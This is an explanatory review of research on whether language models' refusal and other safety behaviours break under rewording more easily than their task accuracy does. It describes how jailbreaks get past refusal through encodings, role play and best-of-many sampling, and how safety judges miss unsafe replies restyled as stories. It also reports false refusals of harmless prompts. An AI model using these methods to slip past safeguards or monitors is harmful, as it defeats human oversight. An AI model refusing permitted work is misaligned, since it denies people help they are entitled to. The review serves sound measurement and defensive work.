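# Are safety behaviours in language models more sensitive to rephrasing than capabilities are?

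## The question and its background

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer a written prompt by producing text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to do tasks well, and also to refuse harmful requests, be honest and avoid doing harm. People phrase their requests in many ways, and a change of wording or layout can alter a model's reply even when the meaning stays the same. It is less clear whether such changes affect safety behaviours more than they affect the model's skill at tasks.

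The same request can be phrased as a command ("Explain how to get red wine out of a wool carpet"), a question ("How do you get red wine out of a wool carpet?") or a list of bullet points ("wool carpet", "red wine stain", "how to remove"). A good answer needs the same facts each time, so a model that can answer the command should also be able to answer the list. Likewise, a model that refuses a harmful request phrased as a command should refuse it as a list, because the answer would be just as harmful.

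Capability means what a model can do, and researchers measure it as accuracy on tasks with known answers. Safety behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests, being honest and avoiding harm, are trained dispositions, and a model that declines to explain something can often explain it. A capability failure is a wrong answer, while a refusal failure is either unsafe compliance (giving useful harmful content in response to a harmful request) or false refusal (turning down a harmless one). Honesty depends on both capability and disposition, because a false statement may come from either ignorance or a weak tendency to tell the truth.

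A surface change alters a prompt's wording, grammar, formatting, language or template and is meant to keep its meaning. A model shows differential brittleness if its safety behaviour changes more than its capability under the same surface change. This matters for measurement because safety benchmarks commonly use only one wording for each item, and if refusal depends heavily on wording, the resulting refusal rate is a poor guide to how often the model refuses the same requests worded differently. Rewording is also one of the few ways to test, without examining a model's internals, whether safety training taught it to decline requests with a certain meaning or only requests that look like those in its training data.

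### How models acquire capabilities and safety behaviours

Training has two main stages. During pretraining, a model processes a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and gains what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls "a broad base of information and contextual understanding". Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant that follows instructions and behaves safely. Commercial developers follow the same order. According to the system card *Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic worked to align the model with the company's written values after pretraining. A system card is a developer's public account of how it trained and tested a model.

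Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example prompts paired with good replies. The model learns to predict each reply token by token, much as it earlier learned to predict ordinary text. At this stage, it learns refusals in the same way as any other reply.

Preference training instead compares whole replies to the same prompt, making the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. In the older version of the method, a separate reward model first learns to predict which replies people prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, holds that preference training generalises far better across domains than fine-tuning on demonstrations does, which is a reason not to think of safety training as rote copying. A statistical survey with the same main title (2026) says preferences are useful for teaching safety in particular because harmlessness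 is hard to write down as one "correct" reply.

The two stages differ enormously in scale. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful case because its makers published all their training data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. Post-training used about 45 billion, by the figures that Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, collected, or less than 1% as much. Safety has a small share even of that. In the fine-tuning data for the smaller of the two reasoning models, 89,642 of 2,268,468 prompts concern safety, about 4%, while mathematics, science and coding take up some 72%. In preference training the safety share is about 6%, or 11,881 prompts of 200,000. The last stage, reinforcement learning, draws on mathematics,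 coding, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category at all. (The smaller model's average safety score rose during that stage anyway, from 67.7 to 70.7.)

Capabilities come mostly from pretraining and safety behaviours mostly from post-training, but the division is only approximate. Bengio and colleagues note that recent capability gains have increasingly come from post-training. The "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training only brings it to the surface. Critics point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with substantial further training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues address the dispute by measuring how long a program must be to get a given score from a model. With only a pretrained model, strong scores in mathematics, translation and instruction following were possible but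 could require programs of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs reached the same scores. This suggests that post-training makes abilities much easier to access, even where it does not create them.

Developers can also teach safety before post-training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models whose developers built the desired values into pretraining, though this remains an exception. In the usual approach, learning safety and learning capabilities seem fairly separate. *Tulu 3* (2024), from which Olmo 3 takes its safety prompts, found safety examples "generally orthogonal" to the rest of the fine-tuning data.

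Safety behaviours are trained on much less data than capabilities are, but this alone does not show that they are more sensitive to rephrasing. Fine-tuning acts on a model that has already learned a lot about which sentences mean the same thing, so a few examples may be enough to attach a new behaviour to a meaning rather than to particular wording. For instance, Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which 1,000 examples turned a pretrained model into a strong follower of instructions, and nobody supposes that such models follow only instructions worded like those 1,000. If safety behaviours are more sensitive to rephrasing, something besides the small amount of data has to explain it.

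### Kinds of surface change

Researchers have altered prompts in many ways, some of which produce text very unlike ordinary language. The table uses the carpet question to show examples, ordered from most to least like ordinary language.

| Kind of change | What happens to the carpet question |
|---|---|
| Formatting | The same content appears as a bulleted list, in capitals or with extra line breaks |
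| Paraphrase | "What's the best way to clean spilt red wine off a wool rug?" |
| Grammar | The command becomes a question, or an active sentence a passive one |
| Requested style | The user wants the same advice in verse, or in words a child would know |
| Chat template | The software puts different markers around the user's turn, or none |
| Translation | The question arrives in Finnish, or partly in Finnish and partly in English |
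| Artificial re-encoding | A reversible code replaces the ordinary spelling |

A layperson would call the first three superficial, and would surely say the same of the chat template once it was explained. The chat template is the fixed set of markers that wraps each turn of a conversation before the model reads it, and most users never see it. Requested style is a doubtful case, since the user is asking for a somewhat different product. Translation keeps the meaning but requires knowledge of another language, and re-encoding requires the model to decode the request before it can answer. A model that refuses a request in English but answers it when encoded has a real weakness. However, that is little evidence of whether a bulleted list would change its behaviour, so findings from one end of the table should not be treated as findings about the other.

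A paraphrase can change the meaning of a prompt, so it needs to be checked. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) produces paraphrases by machine-translating each prompt into an unrelated language and back. The procedure searches for a version whose character-by-character similarity to the original is between 0.30 and 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, because a near-copy would not test the effect of rephrasing and a very different version may have changed the meaning. Since similar spelling doesn't guarantee similar meaning, a language model also compares each version with its original to check whether the intent is the same.

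### The test sets

This research repeatedly uses eight collections of prompts. The first three measure capability, TruthfulQA measures something between capability and honesty, and the other four concern refusal.

- MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional examinations.
- ARC-Challenge: multiple-choice school science questions that simple word-matching methods got wrong.
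- GSM8K: school mathematics problems in words, each needing several steps of arithmetic.
- TruthfulQA: questions on which popular misconceptions lead many people to a false answer.
- AdvBench: some 500 short harmful instructions, which a safe model should refuse.
- HarmBench: a broader set of harmful requests, with a standard method for judging the replies.
- JailbreakBench: 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics.
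- XSTest: harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, for detecting false refusal, with truly unsafe prompts for contrast.

### Why people expect safety to be the more brittle

The expectation that safety behaviours are more sensitive to rephrasing than capabilities comes from a hypothesis about jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that safety training fails in two ways, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

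Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. The conflict is already present during training, because a common training objective penalises the model for drifting too far from its pretrained state even while it is learning to refuse. Once a reply has begun in a compliant way, pretraining favours continuing over an abrupt reversal. This idea is close to the later finding of shallow alignment, which is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply.

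Mismatched generalization occurs when a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training did not cover, because pretraining data are larger and more varied than safety data. For example, a model may learn to read an unusual encoding in pretraining but never be trained to refuse harmful requests written in it. The model can then understand and follow such a request instead of refusing it.

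To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on three commercial models of the time, using 32 harmful prompts from the developers' safety testing. Given the prompts without modification, GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer 3% of the time and Claude v1.3 never did. When the experimenters could pick the most effective attack for each prompt, both models answered all 32. Control experiments supported the first failure mode. Keeping the form of an attack but removing the part meant to create the conflict cut its success on GPT-4 from 22% to 6% in one case and from 25% to zero in another.

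The best evidence for mismatched generalization came from comparing models. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand one kind of encoded request, and 91% of its replies were neither a refusal nor an answer. GPT-4 could read the encoding, but it answered 34% of the harmful requests when it should have refused them. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not help, since each new ability gives safety training more to cover. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

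Claude v1.3 resisted every attack based on role play, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but it also refused a harmless control prompt that used the same role-play framing. The framing seems to have triggered this refusal, which suggests that surface form can cause false refusals as well as unsafe compliance.

If safety failures come from competing objectives, rewording should have little effect on refusal, because the prompt has to add some pressure to comply and a faithful paraphrase adds none. Mismatched generalization predicts a larger effect, but only for some kinds of rewording. Where safety training has covered a kind of variation, as it presumably has for everyday English paraphrase, refusal should hold up about as well as accuracy. A gap between the two should open as prompts move away from the safety data but remain intelligible to the model. It should close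 again once the model can no longer understand the prompts, because it then cannot usefully answer them. Broader safety training should narrow the gap. These predictions are more specific than the claim that safety is brittle, and they would fit a model that kept refusing paraphrased requests but complied when the same requests were re-encoded.

The hypothesis has persisted but has not been settled. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of commercial models and described their confirmation as indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called it "a prominent hypothesis" about failures whose causes remained poorly understood. Retraining experiments have since produced mixed results. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) found that safe behaviour was harder to carry over to new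 tasks than unsafe behaviour, while *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) found that trained safety did transfer to equivalent wordings.

The 2023 experiments also did not adequately measure capability under the same changes. They tested each attack on 32 harmful prompts but only one harmless prompt, which is far too few to show how much the changes would have reduced accuracy.

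## What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison must put changes in refusal and changes in accuracy on a common scale, so testing accuracy on more harmless prompts would have filled only part of the gap in the 2023 experiments. Researchers use several measures of change, and the choice between them can determine which behaviour looks more brittle.

### Four measures of change

Suppose a researcher puts n items to a model, each in its canonical wording (form 0) and in one or more reworded forms. Let y(i, f) be 1 if the model fails on item i in form f, and 0 if it succeeds. On a capability test a failure is a wrong answer, and on a refusal test it is unsafe compliance. The failure rate in form f is F(f) = (1/n) Σ y(i, f), summing over all the items. Four measures follow:

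- Spread, the gap between the best and worst forms: max F(f) − min F(f).
- Flip rate, the share of items whose outcome changes between the canonical form and form f: (1/n) Σ |y(i, 0) − y(i, f)|.
- Any-form failure rate, the share of items on which the model fails at least once: (1/n) Σ max y(i, f), taking the maximum over the forms.
- Noise floor, the flip rate when nothing changes: (1/n) Σ |y(i, 0) − y(i, 0′)|, where 0′ is a second run of the identical prompt.

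Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. When the questions are reworded, it gets 10 of those 80 wrong and 10 of the other 20 right. The same model refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests, but it answers 10 of those 98 when they are reworded.

| Measure | Questions | Harmful requests | Which looks more brittle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures before and after rewording | 20, then 20 | 2, then 12 | Refusal |
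| Spread | 0 points | 10 points | Refusal |
| Flip rate | 20% | 10% | Accuracy |
| Any-form failure rate | 30% | 12% | Accuracy |
| Rise from canonical to any-form failure rate | 10 points | 10 points | Neither |

All these figures are correct, but they have different uses. Someone estimating how much harmful content a model will produce needs the net change in failures. The flip rate is needed to test whether the model responds to meaning or to wording, because it also counts the gains and losses that cancel out in the net change.

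Real models can also have high flip rates while their average accuracy stays steady. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, put paraphrased questions to 13 models and found that overall accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 points. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy by majority vote across wordings was within half a point of its accuracy on the original questions, but its majority outcome differed from its original outcome on 16.5% of them. Some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, which the researchers counted as separate outcomes. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) also found that prompts with similar accuracy could have very different flip rates.

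A lower refusal rate on harmful requests is also ambiguous because the model may have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or more willing to answer everything. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) separates these possibilities using signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no decisions. If H is the share of harmful requests the model refuses and FA is the share of harmless ones it refuses, then its ability to discriminate is d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and its threshold for refusing is c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)], where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve.

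In the example, H falls from 98% to 88%. If false refusals also fell, from 10% to 1.5%, d′ would stay at about 3.3, and the model would simply have become more permissive. If false refusals stayed at 10%, d′ would fall to about 2.5. Only a test that also rewords harmless prompts can distinguish the two cases.

### Counting the worst of several tries

Testing more wordings of a prompt makes a model more likely to fail on at least one, even when no wording is harder than the others. If a model has an independent 5% chance of failing on each wording, its chance of failing on at least one of five is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. Safety papers often report this kind of figure, since a person seeking harmful content needs only one wording that works. Accuracy papers usually report an average across wordings. A model that failed 5% of the time on each wording of both harmful requests and ordinary questions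 could therefore appear to fail on 22.6% of the requests and 5% of the questions.

How much the any-form failure rate rises as more forms are tested depends on whether the same requests keep failing. If the model fails on the same 5% of requests in every form, the any-form rate stays at 5%. In *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of medical models that answer questions about images, individual paraphrases changed one model's answer 4.8% of the time. Among questions with three paraphrases, 12.4% had at least one changed answer, close to the 13.7% expected if the changes were independent.

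Safety researchers have made this mistake even when comparing jailbreaks with each other. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study that reported success rates of 31% for one method and 89% for another. The 31% came from a single reply to each request, and the 89% from the best of 392 replies. With that many tries, even a 1% chance of success per try gives a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

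### Distance from the threshold

Some items flip easily when reworded because the model was already close to the other outcome. Suppose a model gives each request an internal score and refuses when the score passes a threshold, and that rewording adds normally distributed noise to the score, with mean zero and standard deviation s. If a request's score is a distance m (the margin) from the threshold, the outcome flips with probability Φ(−m/s), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability is 2.3% at m = 2s and 31% at m = 0.5s. The same reasoning applies to accuracy if m is the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer.

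Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used an equivalent formula for image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. The formula is exact when the boundary between two outcomes is flat, and they found that real networks came close to matching it. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves a related result, that a classifier's answer can flip only if its margin is no more than √2 times the size of the change in its output scores. The proof doesn't assume a normal distribution or a flat boundary.

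Unequal flip rates therefore need not mean unequal sensitivity. Suppose rewording disturbs refusal and accuracy by the same amount, but the harmful requests are blatant (m = 2s) and the questions are hard (m = 0.5s). Accuracy will then flip more than 13 times as often as refusal. Equal flip rates can mislead too, because doubling both the margin and the disturbance leaves the flip rate unchanged. We can infer only the ratio m/s from flip rates alone, so we also need a separate measure of the margin to compare sensitivity.

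Language models fit this picture fairly well. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) studied a language model that judged which of two replies was better. Repeating the judgement under identical conditions changed the outcome for 43.4% of prompts on which the model had shown no preference, but for only about 5% of those on which its preference was strongest. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, give an example of a margin shrinking gradually. When they removed some accents from a French mathematics question, the model still chose the right answer but assigned it a different probability. When they removed more, it chose a wrong answer.

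There is similar evidence for refusal. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 runs had the same outcome. By that standard, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were. It is debatable whether reproducing a copyrighted passage is harmful, so copyright requests probably lie near the threshold for refusal. The same model will look more brittle on a safety benchmark with many borderline requests than on one with only blatantly harmful requests.

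In the simple version of the margin model, rewording pushes scores equally in both directions. But *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) found that adding irrelevant text shifted margins systematically in models that handle both images and text. With an average shift of b, the flip probability becomes Φ(−(m + b)/s), so a negative b makes successes more likely to turn into failures. All ten refusal flips in the worked example went that way. This does not by itself show a systematic loss of safety, because the model had failed on only two requests to begin with, so at most two could have flipped the other way.

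### Other sources of false differences

Changes in score are generally a poor measure of robustness when the original score is close to 0 or 100%. Almost any random change lowers a near-perfect score, while a score near zero can barely fall. The smallest model that Faghih and colleagues tested got every question in a difficult factual set wrong, in both the original and reworded versions, so its stable accuracy doesn't measure its robustness.

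The same drop in percentage points can also reflect a larger or smaller shift, depending on the starting score. If scores follow a normal distribution across items, a fall from 98% to 88% requires a shift of 0.88 standard deviations, while a fall from 80% to 70% requires only 0.32. Rare failures also make the failure rate hard to estimate. A model that fails on none of 100 requests could still have a true failure rate of almost 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works out how much a single safety evaluation can establish when failures are rare.

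If a paraphrase softens a harmful request into a general question, answering may be right, in which case the change from refusing to answering is not evidence against the model. The equivalent on a mathematics test is a paraphrase that drops a condition from the problem. Faghih and colleagues filtered their paraphrases automatically, then asked people whether the prompts in each of about 1,250 pairs had exactly the same meaning. Agreement was 92–98%, depending on the test set. Harmful requests may be harder to reword faithfully. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, the least faithful paraphrasing method kept the intent only 82% of the time.

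Some test prompts are not clearly harmful even in their original wording. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten prompts that another study had classed as harmful political requests, and judged that answering would clearly break the developer's policy for only one of them. Under the margin model, rewording such prompts should easily change whether they are refused, which would make refusal look fragile because of a flaw in the test set.

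Selection is a more serious problem in the jailbreak literature. Jailbreak researchers try many rewordings and keep those that get past refusal, but few people search as hard for rewordings that cause arithmetic errors. Chance alone would then create an apparent gap between the two. If 20 rewordings each had a true failure rate of 5%, and a researcher tested each on 100 requests, the worst would typically show a failure rate of about 9%. Deliberate searches also find rewordings with real effects. These results show that a weakness exists, but they are poor evidence that refusal is generally more sensitive to rewording than accuracy is.

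### Judges whose verdicts depend on phrasing

An automatic scorer can make a model look more sensitive to rephrasing than it is. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested models on ARC-Challenge with 12 prompt templates. Under a rigid scoring method, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a language model judged whether each reply matched the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Results on individual questions still varied. When people checked samples from six test sets, only 73% of questions had the same verdict under all 12 templates.

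Safety is harder to score, since there is usually no answer key. Suppose a model's true failure rate is α, and a judge flags a share TPR of the failures and wrongly flags a share FPR of the safe replies. The expected measured rate is then TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. But the judge's mix of missed failures and false flags differs between the systems, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. Rewording can likewise change a single system's measured rate without changing its true rate, if it changes the style of the replies and the judge is sensitive to style.

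Some judges are themselves sensitive to rephrasing. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six guard models, which check whether a chatbot's replies are safe. A language model paraphrased the replies, and each guard gave the originals and paraphrases safety scores from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold. A reply counted as flipped if at least one paraphrase scored on the other side of the threshold from the original. The table groups the flip rates by the original score and gives model sizes in billions of parameters.

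| Guard model | Clearly unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous | Clearly safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

The margin model predicts many flips in the ambiguous group, but not such a large difference between clearly safe and clearly unsafe replies, which are equally far from the threshold on the guards' own scale. The guards may really be more sensitive when the content is unsafe, but the paraphrases may also have softened it. In one case, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", which has a different meaning, and the safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90.

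The language model that filtered the paraphrases was unreliable. On a benchmark of sentence pairs, only 64% of those it accepted met the researchers' own standard of equivalence. Its precision was probably higher on the paraphrases, because they were intended to be equivalent, whereas most of the benchmark pairs were not close in meaning. Pinneri and Louizos also report average flip rates of 28–51%, but these averages weight the three groups equally regardless of size, so they are not the share of all replies that flipped.

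Training the guards to give all paraphrases of a reply the same score cut their average flip rates to 7–25%, with accuracy roughly unchanged or slightly better. The gains were less consistent on styles absent from the training, such as legal language and pirate talk, where some guards flipped more often than before on clearly safe replies. Rescaling the guards' confidence without changing any verdict cut flips in ShieldGemma's ambiguous group from 50% to 3%. This drop must have come from different replies now counting as ambiguous, so a guard's stated confidence is an unreliable measure of its margin.

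Other judges have similar weaknesses. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) restyled replies as stories, which raised the rate at which three safety judges missed unsafe replies by 0.12 to 0.24. Reformatting replies as bullet points slightly improved the judges' accuracy. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) left replies unchanged and added text around them, which barely affected most of the eight judges but often changed the verdicts of a few.

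### Conditions for a good test

A good test applies the same surface changes to harmful requests and capability questions, and gives both to the same model under the same settings. The researcher should choose the changes in advance or search equally hard for changes that damage each behaviour. Separate studies of refusal and accuracy seldom use both the same model and the same rewordings, so the most useful evidence comes from experiments that measured the two together. Some of these experiments meet several of the conditions above.

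The test should also check that the model still understands the reworded prompts, because a model that doesn't understand a harmful request can look robustly safe. Harmless requests reworded in the same way can reveal this problem, and they also show whether false refusals have become more or less common. People should check a sample of the rewordings for changes in meaning, and a sample of the judge's verdicts for each form of prompt.

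Safety and accuracy must be measured with the same statistics. If the safety result is the worst of five phrasings, the accuracy result should be too. Reporting both net change and flip rate shows whether gains and losses have cancelled out. Ideally, the researcher would also compare items with similar margins, for example by matching harmful requests with questions that flip equally often when the model runs the same prompt again.

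Those repeated runs also provide the noise floor, which can be substantial. Larsen found that 5–12% of harmful prompts changed outcome at least once in five identical runs at temperature 0, where chance should play almost no part, and 13–24% did at temperature 1. Some of these changes came from inconsistency in the judge, and Larsen counted partial compliance as a separate outcome, which gave results more ways to change. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* counted only new cases of unsafe compliance and found none among 370 requests in either of the two models it reran. The noise floor therefore has to come from the same model, judge and definition of failure as the main result, and from as many repeated runs as there are rewordings.

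## How much task accuracy changes when a prompt is reworded or reformatted

Accuracy can vary widely with a prompt's format, so it is not a fixed baseline for judging refusal. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only details such as capital letters, spacing and punctuation. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats.

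That was an extreme case. The experiment covered 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using few-shot prompts with one or five solved examples before the question. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, though on a fifth of the tasks it was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. A wider search through 320 formats found spreads of up to 56 points for GPT-3.5 and 88 for LLaMA-2-70B, with medians of 6 and 17 respectively.

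In one task, Sclar and colleagues had a model sort passages about stereotypes into four types. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" in the prompt raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so the first format must have pushed the model towards wrong labels. The researchers counted the valid label to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so unreadable answers cannot have caused the low score.

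*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 different characters as the separator between solved examples in a prompt, changing nothing else. On MMLU, accuracy varied by 16–29 points for four open models and by 46 points for GPT-4o, depending on the separator. On ARC-Challenge, the same open models varied by only 2–10 points. Most of GPT-4o's variation came from two characters. It scored 33% with a question mark and 49% with a colon, but 61–79% with the other 28.

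An odd separator may obscure where one example ends and the next begins. When the prompt named the separator, Qwen2.5-7B's average MMLU accuracy rose from 50% to 64%. Training seems to matter too. The MMLU accuracy of a small Llama model that Su and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary instruction data varied by only about 1 point.

These results are a poor baseline for refusal. Safety tests usually present a harmful request without solved examples, so there are no separators to affect the model's answers. Four of the six models that Sclar and colleagues tested also had no training in following or refusing instructions.

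### Answers that a scorer cannot read

Some apparent losses of accuracy come from scoring. Many benchmarks use a simple program to extract the answer from each reply and count the reply as wrong if the program can't find one. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) measured how much this matters by placing the same questions in five "wrappers", templates that ask for the answer in different forms. Four models answered 200 questions from each of seven tasks, five times per wrapper, which gave 140,000 outputs. The table shows the gap between the best and worst wrapper, averaged over the tasks.

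| Model | Gap in accuracy (points) | Gap in share of readable answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

One wrapper asked for the answer in JSON with no other markup. Phi-4 began 85% of these replies with an opening code-block marker. The scorer could read only 2.8% of the model's answers, and the model's accuracy was 0.7%. Across all the results, Mehta found that a 10-point rise in the share of readable answers was associated with a rise of about 8 points in accuracy, controlling for differences between models, tasks and wrappers.

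Part of that relationship is automatic, because an unreadable answer always counts as wrong. The experiment also limited replies to 24 tokens, and one wrapper asked the model to reason before answering, which would often have used up the limit. Phi-4's failure to follow the JSON instruction would matter to a programmer who needed that output, but it is very weak evidence of whether Phi-4 could answer the questions correctly.

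Hua and colleagues argue more generally that much of the reported sensitivity is an artefact of rigid grading. Besides the sharp fall in Gemma 2's variation, they found that the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge changed much less between templates when a language model graded the answers, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based scorer that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the language model's, so the sensitivity seems to come from rigid rules rather than from automatic scoring in general.

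This argument is convincing for large swings in average accuracy, but less so for individual questions. When people graded the answers, the verdict was the same under all 12 templates for 86% of sampled ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 52% of those sampled from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. A single new template would change fewer verdicts than these figures suggest, but some verdicts clearly still change when people do the grading.

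### Rewording the question itself

Unlike Hua and colleagues, who reworded the instructions around each question, Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions themselves. They also let models answer in their own words, so their experiment is a good test of the grading argument. They tested 13 models on four benchmarks: GSM8K, TruthfulQA, MATH-500 (a harder mathematics set), and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

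GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, following tips such as reordering clauses or using a more formal tone. The researchers discarded any version that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then checked that each remaining version asked for exactly the same information, and another model checked that the original and the paraphrase implied each other.

For the factual questions, four language models graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a grade counted only if at least three agreed. For mathematics, equivalent numbers, such as 0.25 and 1/4, counted as the same answer. The models being tested ran with deterministic settings so that their answers would not vary by chance.

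Average accuracy never changed by more than 7.3 points, but individual questions were less stable. Faghih and colleagues compared the outcome on the original wording with the most common outcome across the paraphrases, and found that up to 23% of questions changed. Up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting outcomes. Both maxima come from a Qwen 3 model with only 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. GPT-4.1 did better:

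| GPT-4.1 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original wording | 94.0% | 76.3% |
| Average accuracy across paraphrases | 89.7% | 73.7% |
| Accuracy by majority vote | 93.6% | 75.1% |
| Questions changing between correct and not correct | 3.1% | 7.6% |
| "Any" accuracy | 96.5% | 85.7% |
| "Strict" accuracy | 70.0% | 58.5% |

The fourth row compares the original wording with the majority vote. The TruthfulQA figure leaves out changes between a wrong answer and no answer. Including them would raise it to 9.1%.

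"Any" accuracy is the share of questions that the model answered correctly in at least one wording, and "strict" accuracy is the share it answered correctly in every wording. Faghih and colleagues treat the first as a sign of what the model knows and the second as a measure of what it can reliably do. Subtracting strict accuracy from 100% gives the any-form failure rate, which is the share of questions the model got wrong in at least one wording. For GPT-4.1, this rate was 30% on GSM8K and 41.5% on TruthfulQA, compared with 6% and 24% for the original wording alone. The any-form failure rates are the figures to compare with worst-case results for refusal.

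Faghih and colleagues give a second, higher figure for strict accuracy on GSM8K, 87.2%, but it conflicts with their other results. On average, the more common outcome for a problem, right or wrong, covered 94.7% of its wordings. That share can't be below half for any problem, so at least 10.6% of the problems must have had mixed results. If strict accuracy were 87.2%, at most 9.3% could have.

Even the lower figure may reflect flaws in the paraphrases as much as the model's sensitivity to rewording. People disagreed with the automatic filter on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs they checked, and each problem had 8.4 paraphrases on average. If 7.6% of paraphrases were flawed and these were spread at random, almost half of the problems would have at least one. The models that scored 94% or more on the original wording all had strict accuracies between 67% and 74%, as we would expect if the same flawed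 paraphrases caused errors in all of them.

Results from a stricter filter support this explanation for strong models. When GPT-5 also had to accept each paraphrase, human agreement rose to about 97.7%, and the share of GSM8K problems on which GPT-4.1's outcome changed fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. Up to a third of GPT-4.1's sensitivity may therefore have come from changes in meaning. The share for GPT-3.5 stayed at about 12.7%, so its sensitivity seems to be real.

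Rigid grading cannot explain the remaining variation, though unreliable grading might explain a little of it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two model judges received their instructions in two equivalent wordings and chose the better of two replies. One judge preferred the same reply under both wordings on only eight of ten questions, and the other on only seven. However, choosing between two replies is usually harder than checking an answer against a known one, and Faghih and colleagues kept the grading instructions constant.

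Run-to-run variation could also contribute, since Larsen's repeated runs differed even at temperature 0. A flip rate of 2–3% on GSM8K is low enough that repeated runs of the original questions would be needed to show that wording caused it.

### Memorised benchmark wording

Benchmark questions are often available online, so a model may have seen them during pretraining. If it has memorised the answer to a particular wording, rewording the question will lower its score without revealing any weakness in its general ability. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) suggests this as one explanation for lower accuracy on reworded ARC questions. It tested two 7-billion-parameter models on about 300 questions from ARC-Challenge and 300 from ARC-Easy, and rewording lowered their accuracy by 6–10 points.

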